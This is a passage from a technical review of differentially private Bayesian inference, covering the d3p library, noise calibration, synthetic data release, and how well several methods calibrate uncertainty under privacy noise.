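    beta = sample("beta", Normal(g @ M.T, 1).to_event(1))
```

The likelihood line then selects the coefficients for each person's country, and the guide describes M instead of `beta`. The inference code changes only to pass in the extra data. The guide contains no parameters for individual countries, so their coefficients keep a standard deviation of at least 1 around the pattern in M, however much data each country has. Prediger and colleagues do not discuss this limitation. An analyst who wants to learn about one particular country would need a richer guide.

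### Gradients and random batches

Machine learning software normally returns one gradient for a whole batch, but DPVI has to clip each person's gradient separately. Processing one person at a time would waste the parallel hardware, so d3p uses JAX to turn the gradient function for one record into a function that handles the whole batch. Private steps still take longer than ordinary ones, and their running time grows linearly with the batch size.

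The privacy analysis also requires a fresh random batch at every step, so that Bob's record has the same small chance of appearing in each batch, whatever happened before. Ordinary training instead shuffles the data once and works through it in order, so his record appears exactly once per pass. Drawing a new batch thousands of times can be slow, particularly on a GPU, because the standard shuffling algorithm works sequentially.

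Prediger and colleagues solve this with a Feistel network, a construction from cryptography that scrambles the whole numbers below a power of two. It splits the bits of a number into two halves and repeatedly changes one half using a keyed function of the other. Each change is reversible, so no two inputs produce the same output. To draw a batch of B records, d3p scrambles the numbers from 0 to B − 1 with a new key and uses the results as record numbers. If a result exceeds the largest record number, d3p scrambles it again until it no longer does.

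With 500 records, the network works on 512 numbers, only 12 of which are out of range. In the worst case, when the number of records is just above a power of two, a draw needs two evaluations on average and at most seven in 99% of cases. All draws can run in parallel. Compared with JAX's built-in sampler, this method saves about 0.1 seconds per pass over 60,000 images, or 15% of the running time for a small model.

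### Calibrating the noise

`approximate_sigma` uses the Fourier accountant, which Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, developed as a tighter alternative to the moments accountant. It works with the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Let s be the total loss over T steps and ω_T its probability density. Then

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \int_{\varepsilon}^{\infty}\left(1-e^{\varepsilon-s}\right)\omega_T(s)\,ds$$

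The losses from each step add up, so ω_T is the T-fold convolution of the density for one step. The fast Fourier transform turns this convolution into an ordinary power, which a computer can evaluate quickly on a fine grid. This method gives the exact value of δ up to a numerical error that Koskela and colleagues estimate, whereas the moments accountant gives only an upper bound. The tighter calculation lets the analyst add less noise for the same ε. `approximate_sigma` searches for the noise level at which the accountant returns the ε the user wants.

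The density for one step depends on how the software draws batches and on which data sets count as neighbours. Koskela and colleagues reduce the problem to comparing two one-dimensional distributions, with the clipping threshold as the unit:

| Neighbours | Batches | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove one record | Each record enters independently with probability q (Poisson sampling) | (1 − q) N(0, σ²) + q N(1, σ²) | N(0, σ²) |
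| Replace one record | Fixed size, no repeats | (1 − q) N(0, σ²) + q N(1, σ²) | (1 − q) N(0, σ²) + q N(−1, σ²) |

Prediger and colleagues define neighbouring data sets as differing by the addition or removal of one record, but this definition doesn't match their Feistel sampler, which draws batches of fixed size. If a record is removed, another takes its place in each batch that would have included it, so the sum of gradients in that batch can change by two clipped gradients instead of one.

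The mismatch changes ε by about a factor of two. In the image benchmark described below, Prediger and colleagues used σ = 1.5 and reported ε ≈ 0.5. A Gaussian approximation to the total privacy loss gives ε ≈ 0.5 for adding or removing a record with Poisson sampling, and ε ≈ 1.0 for replacing a record with fixed-size batches. The published value therefore appears to have been calculated for a sampling method that the software did not use.

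The developers have since added a Poisson sampler and a function called `approximate_sigma_remove_relation` to the development version of *d3p*. The function's name suggests that the older `approximate_sigma` assumes replacement, which would match the Feistel sampler, but this is undocumented. Users can check by giving their noise level to the package *Fourier Accountant for Differential Privacy*, which has separate functions for the two definitions.

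Replacement is also the more relevant definition for many medical data sets. *Beyond Membership* (2025) shows that values of ε for adding or removing a record overstate the protection of someone the attacker already knows is in the data. For example, if Bob's neighbours know that he was a patient at the hospital, he still needs his diagnosis kept private.

### Risks in the implementation

d3p assumes that each person contributes exactly one record. If a patient's ten hospital visits fill ten rows, the stated ε protects each visit but not the patient. With δ = 0, the bound for all ten visits together would be ten times as large. Repeated measurements are common in health data, so analysts often have to combine each patient's rows into one record first.

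Prediger and colleagues also warned that computers do not match the mathematics exactly, and that this could void the privacy guarantee. An attacker who can predict the random numbers can subtract the noise. Computers also round real numbers, and the rounding errors can leak information about the data. For these reasons they described d3p as a research tool.

Version 0.2.0, archived on 1 December 2022 (Heikkilä, 2022, *DPBayes/d3p*), addressed the first problem by drawing the privacy noise from a cryptographic random number generator by default. The developers of this generator, *jax-chacha-prng*, caution that they have not hardened it against attacks and that it assumes a trusted machine. Finite precision remains a problem, and the project's change log, *ChangeLog.txt*, lists no fix for it. Prediger and colleagues had suggested the discrete Gaussian mechanism, which adds whole-number noise,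 as a possible solution.

The same release corrected an error that had scaled the noise by the batch size. The error made earlier results less accurate but did not weaken privacy. An error that added too little noise would be more dangerous and just as easy to miss, because nobody can tell from a fitted posterior how much noise was added.

In November 2026, d3p 0.2.0 was still the latest release on PyPI, the main repository for Python packages. The changelog lists the Poisson sampler under version 0.3.0, so users have to install the development version to get it. d3p sets no upper limit on the NumPyro version, so a new NumPyro release can break it. The developers offer an installation option with older versions known to work together.

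### Speed and accuracy

Prediger and colleagues compared d3p with TensorFlow Privacy on variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress images and learn to generate similar ones. They used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). Each model trained for 20 epochs, or passes over the data, on one GPU with batches of 128 images. The results are averages over 20 runs, and the loss is the negative ELBO on test images, so lower is better:

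| Data | Software | Private: seconds per epoch | Private: loss | Non-private: seconds per epoch | Non-private: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | d3p / NumPyro | 0.56 | 174 | 0.34 | 100 |
| MNIST | TensorFlow | 6.43 | 171 | 1.58 | 106 |
| Fashion-MNIST | d3p / NumPyro | 0.55 | 305 | 0.33 | 244 |
| Fashion-MNIST | TensorFlow | 7.19 | 303 | 1.70 | 244 |
| CIFAR-10 | d3p / NumPyro | 4.22 | 2,123 | 1.64 | 1,903 |
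| CIFAR-10 | TensorFlow | 49.34 | 2,129 | 2.23 | 2,039 |

d3p was more than ten times as fast on all three. On MNIST, part of this advantage has nothing to do with privacy, since NumPyro was already almost five times as fast without it. CIFAR-10 shows the benefit of the gradient computation more clearly: privacy made d3p 2.6 times slower and TensorFlow 22 times slower.

d3p is fast, but its private models can be inaccurate. On MNIST the loss is about 174 with privacy and 100 without, and neither framework learned CIFAR-10 well under DP. The size of the models explains much of this. The MNIST network has 688,884 parameters, and each receives its own noise. At σ = 1.5, the noise vector is about 1,245 times as long as the clipping threshold, while the sum of the clipped gradients of 128 images is at most 128 times as long. d3p can run such models, but DPVI is much better suited to small ones.

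### Prior knowledge and small data sets

Prediger and colleagues tested a small model, the hierarchical regression above, on 500 synthetic records in three groups, with δ = 1/500. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. At ε = 4 and above, private inference was about as accurate on average as non-private inference, but it varied more between runs. At ε = 2 it was less accurate, but still better than a non-private logistic regression that ignored the groups. Accuracy fell rapidly with fewer than 500 records.

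Accuracy kept improving or levelled off as the number of training steps rose to 100,000, despite the extra noise at each step. Running 100,000 steps took less than 15 seconds on a laptop. At least for this model, this makes the number of steps easier to choose, because an analyst can pick a large one.

Prediger and colleagues argue that the result at ε = 2 shows how prior knowledge reduces the privacy budget needed, because an analyst who writes the groups into the model does not have to use budget to discover them. The argument is plausible, but this experiment supports it only indirectly. The synthetic data had exactly the structure of the hierarchical model, and the simpler regression could not have represented the group differences however much data it had. A better test would compare private models with and without the prior knowledge at the same ε. The privacy guarantee is also weak,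 because ε = 2 and δ = 1/500 are both higher than commonly recommended.

### Publishing synthetic data

One intended use of d3p is to publish artificial records in place of sensitive ones. Jälkö, Lagerspetz and colleagues (2021) developed this approach with Honkela in *Privacy-preserving data sharing via probabilistic modeling*. The data holder fits a model under DP, draws parameters from the approximate posterior, and uses them to draw artificial records from the model. Analysing these records uses no further privacy budget. In a test on mobile phone data at ε = 1, even a single synthetic data set gave more accurate results than splitting the same privacy budget among ten separate queries.

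The main experiment used health records of 226,372 men and 208,148 women. An earlier study of these data had found that people with diabetes were more likely to die of alcohol-related causes. Jälkö and colleagues fitted a mixture model with ten components, generated synthetic records and repeated the original regression on them. They counted the finding as reproduced if all three types of diabetes treatment had a positive and statistically significant association with these deaths. They ran each version 100 times.

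They also tested the value of prior knowledge more directly by comparing three versions of the model at the same ε. The simplest had no special structure, the second treated men and women separately, and the most detailed also included the rules linking death to the end of a person's follow-up. For men at ε = 1, the most detailed version raised the rate of reproduction by almost 40% and reproduced the finding with high probability. For women, this required ε = 4. The rule that living people have no cause of death reveals nothing about anyone, but the difference between the sexes came from the earlier study of the same people, and the stated ε does not cover that use of their data.

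The estimated effects show what the reproduction rate leaves out. Each number below is a regression coefficient, the logarithm of how many times higher the death rate is than among people without diabetes:

| Group and treatment | Deaths | Original data | Synthetic, ε = 1 | Synthetic, ε = 4 | Synthetic, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, tablets only | 1,052 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
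| Men, insulin only | 480 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Women, tablets only | 254 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Women, insulin only | 117 | 1.68 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 1.52 |

For women on insulin, the original coefficient corresponds to a death rate 5.4 times as high, and the average coefficient at ε = 1 to one only 2.5 times as high. Both show an increase, but a health authority would draw quite different conclusions from them. Women had only 520 alcohol-related deaths, against 2,312 among men, and DP makes rare characteristics harder to preserve. The evidence in the original data was also weak. Even without privacy, about 30% of the results from resampling the women's records were not statistically significant. The columns without privacy also show error from the model itself. More mixture components would reduce this error but make private fitting harder.

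*Collaborative learning from distributed data with differentially private synthetic data*, a 2024 follow-up, applied the idea to several medical centres. Each centre published synthetic data, which any centre could combine with its own real records. The paper reports that most centres got better predictions this way than from their local data alone.

An ordinary regression on synthetic records treats them as real, so its standard errors ignore the noise added for privacy. d3p does not correct for this, because it fits models to the original data and cannot start from a noisy release. Eng, Awan and colleagues (2024) offer an R package, *dapper*, that can. Given a published noisy statistic and a description of the noise, it samples from a posterior that accounts for that noise. In their comparison of eight packages, d3p is the only one that fits Bayesian models privately, and dapper is the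 only one that does Bayesian inference from an existing private release.

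## Whether private posteriors give trustworthy uncertainty estimates

The case for Bayesian inference under DP is that a posterior can account for the privacy noise. A posterior expresses uncertainty given what the analyst observed, which under DP is a noisy output. The distribution of the noise is public because, as Eng and colleagues point out, a data holder can publish the noise mechanism without compromising privacy. The analyst can therefore model the noise like any other measurement error. If the model is right, the resulting intervals are calibrated, so 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. This helps in practice only if a computer can find the posterior for realistic models.

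Alrawajfeh and colleagues define the noise-aware posterior by treating the data set D as unknown. For parameters θ and a private output z, it is

$$p(\theta \mid z) \propto p(\theta)\int p(z \mid D)\,p(D \mid \theta)\,dD$$

Each part of this formula can cause problems. The likelihood p(D | θ) may describe the population badly. The term p(z | D) must describe everything the algorithm does to the data, including clipping and adding noise. The integral runs over all possible data sets, so it usually needs an approximation, which may be inaccurate or slow.

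### Counting the noise in a simple case

Suppose a hospital uses the Gaussian mechanism with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ to release the mean of 1,000 values that lie between 0 and 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.25. Replacing one value moves the mean by at most 0.001, so the classical formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.048. The sampling error, which exists with or without privacy, is only 0.25/√1000 ≈ 0.008.

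An analyst who ignores the noise reports the released mean ± 0.015 as a 95% interval. The actual error has a standard deviation of √(0.048² + 0.008²) ≈ 0.049, so this interval contains the true mean only about 25% of the time. An interval that accounts for the noise is ± 0.096, about six times as wide. The analytic Gaussian mechanism, a tighter calibration, would cut the noise's standard deviation to about 0.031, but the naive interval would still contain the true mean only 37% of the time. With 100,000 values and the classical formula, that figure would rise to about 90%, because privacy noise shrinks faster than sampling error as data accumulate.

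*Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (Asiaee and Pal, 2026) shows the same problem in simulations. For the mean of 1,000 Gaussian records at ε = 0.1, intervals that accounted for the privacy noise covered the truth in 95.0% of runs. Coverage was 14.6% when synthetic records were generated from the private estimate and analysed as real data. In another experiment, coverage fell from 68.5% with as many synthetic records as real ones to 13.6% with 50 times as many, because the extra records narrow the interval without removing the privacy noise.

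Asiaee and Pal's non-Bayesian method computes an ordinary estimate from a noisy sufficient statistic and adds the variance due to privacy to the usual sampling variance. So for simple models, trustworthy uncertainty estimates depend on accounting for the privacy noise, and computing a posterior is only one way to do that.

### Why DPVI's intervals are too narrow

Plain DPVI ignores the noise in the same way. It returns q(θ; ξ_T), where ξ_T contains the means and standard deviations after the last step, and treats ξ_T as the optimum of the ELBO. But the parameters never settle at the optimum, because every step adds fresh noise. For one parameter with learning rate η, sampling fraction κ, curvature a of the objective and noise of standard deviation τ, Alrawajfeh and colleagues find that the long-run variance around the optimum is about

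$$\frac{\eta\,\tau^2}{2a\kappa}$$

DPVI's posterior does not include this variance. A lower learning rate reduces the variance but slows the approach to the optimum. Jälkö and colleagues note in the DPVIm paper that lowering the rate only towards the end may not help either, because the parameters may already be far from the optimum.

The same paper explains why the noise damages the standard deviations more than the means. Suppose the software optimises u = ln s, the logarithm of a standard deviation s. If g is the gradient for the matching mean and z is the standard normal number drawn in that step, the gradient for u is

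$$g_u = s\,z\,g + 1$$

Both gradients receive noise of the same size. When s is 0.01, the part of g_u that depends on the data is typically about a hundredth of g, so the noise swamps it. Starting with small standard deviations, a common way to help the means converge quickly, makes this worse.

In the formula, the data enter g_u only through g, so DPVIm can remedy the problem by clipping and perturbing g alone, then computing g_u from the noisy version. This second step is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss. Jälkö and colleagues call the resulting gradients "aligned". Scaling up g_u before clipping also balances the two parts, but the longer gradient then requires more noise.

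They tested the change on UK Biobank records of 58,261 people, using a model that relates social and economic factors to coronavirus infection, at ε = 1. Aligned gradients gave small errors in both means and standard deviations for a range of starting values, and plain DPVI did not. Lengthening the runs from 200 to 8,000 passes over the data closed the gap for the means but not for the standard deviations. An analyst who judges a long DPVI run by its point estimates could therefore miss that its uncertainty estimates are still wrong.

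With aligned gradients, there is also less reason to follow the original advice to ignore correlations between parameters. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix still has many more numbers to fit, but only the gradients of the means now need noise. In simulated linear regressions at ε = 1, fitting such a Gaussian with aligned gradients gave better predictions than plain DPVI, even when the data had few correlations.

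DPVIm accounts for the remaining noise by averaging the parameters over the late part of the run and adding the variance of these late values to the posterior variance. On the Adult income data, the spread of late values within one run was close to the spread of final values across 50 runs, so a single run contains usable information about the noise. However, the comparison included only coefficients that passed a simple convergence test, which fits a straight line to the late values and checks that it is nearly flat. On the Biobank data, one change of starting values made the averaged results more variable than the last iterate. Jälkö and colleagues suspect that the convergence test failed.

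### Inferring the optimum from noisy gradients

Noise-aware DPVI, which Alrawajfeh, Jälkö and Honkela presented in 2025, treats the noisy gradients as data. The privacy guarantee covers every gradient and intermediate parameter value, so an analyst can reuse them all without further privacy loss.

Let ξ* be the true optimum. Close to it, the loss (the negative ELBO) is roughly quadratic, so its gradient is roughly A(ξ − ξ*), where the matrix A contains the curvatures. A random batch gives on average a fraction κ of the full gradient. If clipping has no effect, the noisy gradient at step t + 1 then follows

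$$\tilde g_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\kappa A(\xi_t-\xi^*),\ \tau^2 I+\Sigma_{\text{sub}}\right)$$

where Σ_sub is the variance from choosing a random batch. The authors found that they could usually set it to zero because the privacy noise was much larger.

This is a linear regression of gradients on parameters, and the optimum is the point where the line crosses zero. For example, if the gradients for one parameter average −6 while it is near 1.8 and +4 while it is near 2.3, the line crosses zero at 2.1. The run may happen to end at 2.3, but the regression uses all the late steps. Fitting it with Bayesian inference gives a distribution for ξ*, which is wide when the gradients leave the optimum uncertain. The final posterior averages the variational approximation over this distribution:

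$$\tilde p(\theta) = \int q(\theta;\xi^*)\,p(\xi^* \mid \text{noisy run})\,d\xi^*$$

In practice, a sampler draws many values of ξ* and the method mixes the corresponding Gaussians. If q has standard deviation s and the uncertainty about its mean has standard deviation v, the mixture has standard deviation √(s² + v²), because the variances add as they did for the hospital's mean. The regression never reconstructs individual records, so the computation it needs does not grow with the number of people in the data.

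### Coverage and calibration in the experiments

To measure coverage, Alrawajfeh and colleagues drew parameters from the prior, generated data from the model, ran the private algorithm and checked whether its credible regions contained the parameters. A method that ignores the data and returns the prior can also have perfect coverage, so they adapted TARP, a test published by Pablo Lemos and others in 2023 that places the regions around arbitrary reference points. The posterior is exact if coverage is correct at every probability level and for every way of choosing these points, including ways that depend on the data, but an experiment can try only some of them.

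Each test used 500 simulated data sets of 5,000 records, with δ = 10⁻⁵, and was repeated 20 times. The comparison included two methods by Garrett Bernstein and Daniel Sheldon, who add noise to sufficient statistics and account for that noise in the posterior. The numbers below are root-mean-square differences between stated and actual coverage. A perfect method scores 0, and one whose regions never contain the truth scores about 0.58.

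| Model | ε | Noise-aware DPVI | Bernstein and Sheldon | DPVIm | DPVI, last iterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma–exponential | 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.232 |
| Beta–Bernoulli (the coin) | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.273 |
| Dirichlet–categorical | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.251 | 0.355 |
| Ten-dimensional linear regression | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.301 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Ten-dimensional linear regression | 1.0 | 0.027 | 0.323 | 0.584 | 0.360 |

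The last iterate of DPVI is badly wrong in every row. Noise-aware DPVI is about as good as the older method in the three simple models and clearly better in the regression. DPVIm worked well for two of the simple models but failed completely in the regression. Computing the distribution of ξ* with a Gaussian approximation instead of the sampler takes less computation, but it raised the regression error at ε = 0.1 from 0.036 to 0.078.

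Nobody knows the true coefficients for logistic regression on the Adult data, so the evaluation measured the calibration of the predictions instead. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of a high income do have one. At ε = 0.1, the calibration error averaged over 20 runs was 0.061 for noise-aware DPVI and 0.120 for the last iterate. At ε = 1, the errors were 0.024 and 0.054. Individual runs varied widely at ε = 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.031 and 0.065, but the difference between the averages is large compared with their uncertainty.

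This evidence from real data is encouraging, but good predictions do not guarantee good intervals for the coefficients, which medical researchers often want. The coverage tests do check parameters, but they use data generated from the fitted model, so they cannot show what happens when the model is wrong.

### Clipping, learning rates and tuning

The theory behind noise-aware DPVI requires the clipping threshold to exceed every per-example gradient, so that none are clipped. Alrawajfeh and colleagues say the method can still work when some gradients are clipped, provided the linear model describes the noisy gradients. But a linear model can fit well and still give the wrong optimum. In the earlier example with records 0, 0 and 9 and a clipping threshold of 1, the clipped gradients near m = 0.5 add up to exactly 1 − 2m. A regression would fit this line perfectly and place the optimum at 0.5,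 although the true mean is 3, and running more steps would make that estimate look more certain without correcting it.

Asiaee and Pal measured how much clipping can reduce interval coverage in a simulated logistic regression with 1,000 records at ε = 1. When they clipped each person's measurements to length 0.5, their 95% intervals covered the true coefficients only 11.6% of the time, even though the intervals accounted for the noise. Intervals from a second estimator, which models the noisy statistic explicitly, covered them 8.8% of the time. At lengths of 2 to 3, coverage was between 81% and 98%. Looser clipping kept coverage high, but the extra noise made the estimates less accurate.

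Noise-aware DPVI is also sensitive to the learning rate. If the steps are too small, the parameters barely move around the optimum and the regression cannot estimate the slope. If they are too large, the parameters leave the region where the loss is roughly quadratic. The rule of thumb derived in the paper makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the noise level and to the square root of the number of steps, but the analyst still has to choose its constant.

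Uninformative priors for the regression also worked poorly. The paper instead centres the prior for ξ* on the average of the late parameter values and sets the prior for A from the same run. This uses the same noisy output twice, which can make a posterior too narrow, although the simulations show no serious harm in the models tested. Some of the other settings were chosen by hand, and the paper does not count the privacy loss from choosing them.

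The approximation q is a further limit because it still has to describe the uncertainty that would exist without privacy, and the experiments used uncorrelated Gaussians. Alrawajfeh and colleagues write that "Bayesian inference should be a very natural companion to DP", but admit that noise-aware inference has proved difficult. They say this is because general-purpose methods such as MCMC do not account for the accuracy of their own results.

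### Working from noisy summaries

Bernstein and Sheldon avoid many of these problems by adding noise only once. If s is the true sufficient statistic and z the noisy one, their posterior requires only the distribution of s given the parameters and the known distribution of z given s. Since s is a sum over many records, they approximate its distribution given the parameters by a Gaussian. In regression, the measurements are private too, so the method also has to model them, and Bernstein and Sheldon assume that they are Gaussian.

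*Differentially Private Bayesian Inference for Generalized Linear Models* (Kulkarni, Jälkö and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to logistic and Poisson regression. These models lack exact sufficient statistics, so the method uses a short list of sums that approximates the information in the data. For logistic regression with four measurements per person, the list has 14 sums: four products of the outcome and a measurement, and ten squares and pairwise products of the measurements. The data holder adds noise to the sums once, and the analyst can then run a sampler for as long as necessary.

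On 8,000 Adult records at ε = 0.1, the private posteriors were close to the non-private ones, while those from a private Langevin sampler were biased and much too wide. Kulkarni and colleagues report that accuracy falls sharply when the vector of true coefficients has length 3 or more, probably because their series approximation becomes inaccurate. They also used the non-private estimate to limit the size of the coefficients, and the stated ε does not cover this use. In a real application, the limit would have to come from outside knowledge or a separate private estimate. For moderate effects and a few measurements, their method looks easier to trust than DPVI, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of measurements.

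Synthetic data need different treatment because many users will analyse them with ordinary software. Ossi Räisä, Jälkö, Samuel Kaski and Honkela developed a method for this in 2023. Alrawajfeh and colleagues describe it as learning a noise-aware posterior from noisy counts of how often combinations of values occur. The data holder can then publish several synthetic data sets, each generated from a different draw of the parameters. Users analyse each set separately and combine the results by multiple imputation, a standard technique for missing data, so differences between the sets widen the final interval.

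Data-augmentation MCMC comes closest to computing the full integral over data sets. Nianqiao Ju and others proposed it in 2022, and the dapper package implements it. The sampler keeps an imaginary copy of the confidential data. It draws parameters given this copy, then proposes a replacement for each imaginary record and is more likely to accept it if the new copy fits the published statistic better. For example, if the published number of heads is 7.4 and the copy has five, the sampler accepts changing a tail to a head more readily than the reverse.

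Eng and colleagues show that this approach can include clipping, because the sampler needs only the probability of the published output given a complete data set. It therefore accounts directly for a source of bias that noise-aware DPVI assumes is absent. However, every sweep visits every record, and applying the approach to a DPVI run would also require thousands of new gradients for each proposed record. It is much better suited to the release of a few statistics.

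### When the model is wrong

None of these corrections helps if the likelihood is wrong. Sohn and Ročková (2026), in *Private Generative Bootstrap via Blocking*, tested Bernstein and Sheldon's regression method on data in which 10% of the errors had eight times the usual standard deviation. The method's coverage got worse as the number of records rose from 10,000 to 40,000, which Sohn and Ročková attribute to its assumption of Gaussian errors. More data reduce the privacy noise, but they narrow the posterior even when the model does not fit.

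Their alternative needs no likelihood. The analyst instead chooses a loss function, such as one that gives less weight to outliers, and the target is the parameter value that minimises the average loss in the population. To measure uncertainty, the method divides people into random groups and gives each group a random weight. A neural network learns from noisy gradients how the best parameter value changes with these weights, and can then produce any number of draws without further privacy loss. In the regressions with outliers, the method's intervals were the narrowest of the methods compared, and their coverage stayed near 95%.

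The ranking changed when the model was correct. For the means of Gaussian and exponential data, Bernstein and Sheldon's method generally had the smallest errors and the shortest intervals, with coverage close to 95%. Methods that don't use a correct model tend to have wider intervals because they use less information.

The new method was also less reliable on real data. Sohn and Ročková used US Census records from 1980 and 2000 to estimate how wages rise with education, and checked how often the private 95% intervals contained the non-private estimate. At ε = 1, the intervals contained it in 70% of cases for 1980 and 68% for 2000. At ε = 4, the figures were 84% and 82%. Intervals from a private Langevin sampler always contained the estimate, but at ε = 1 they were five to eight times as wide.
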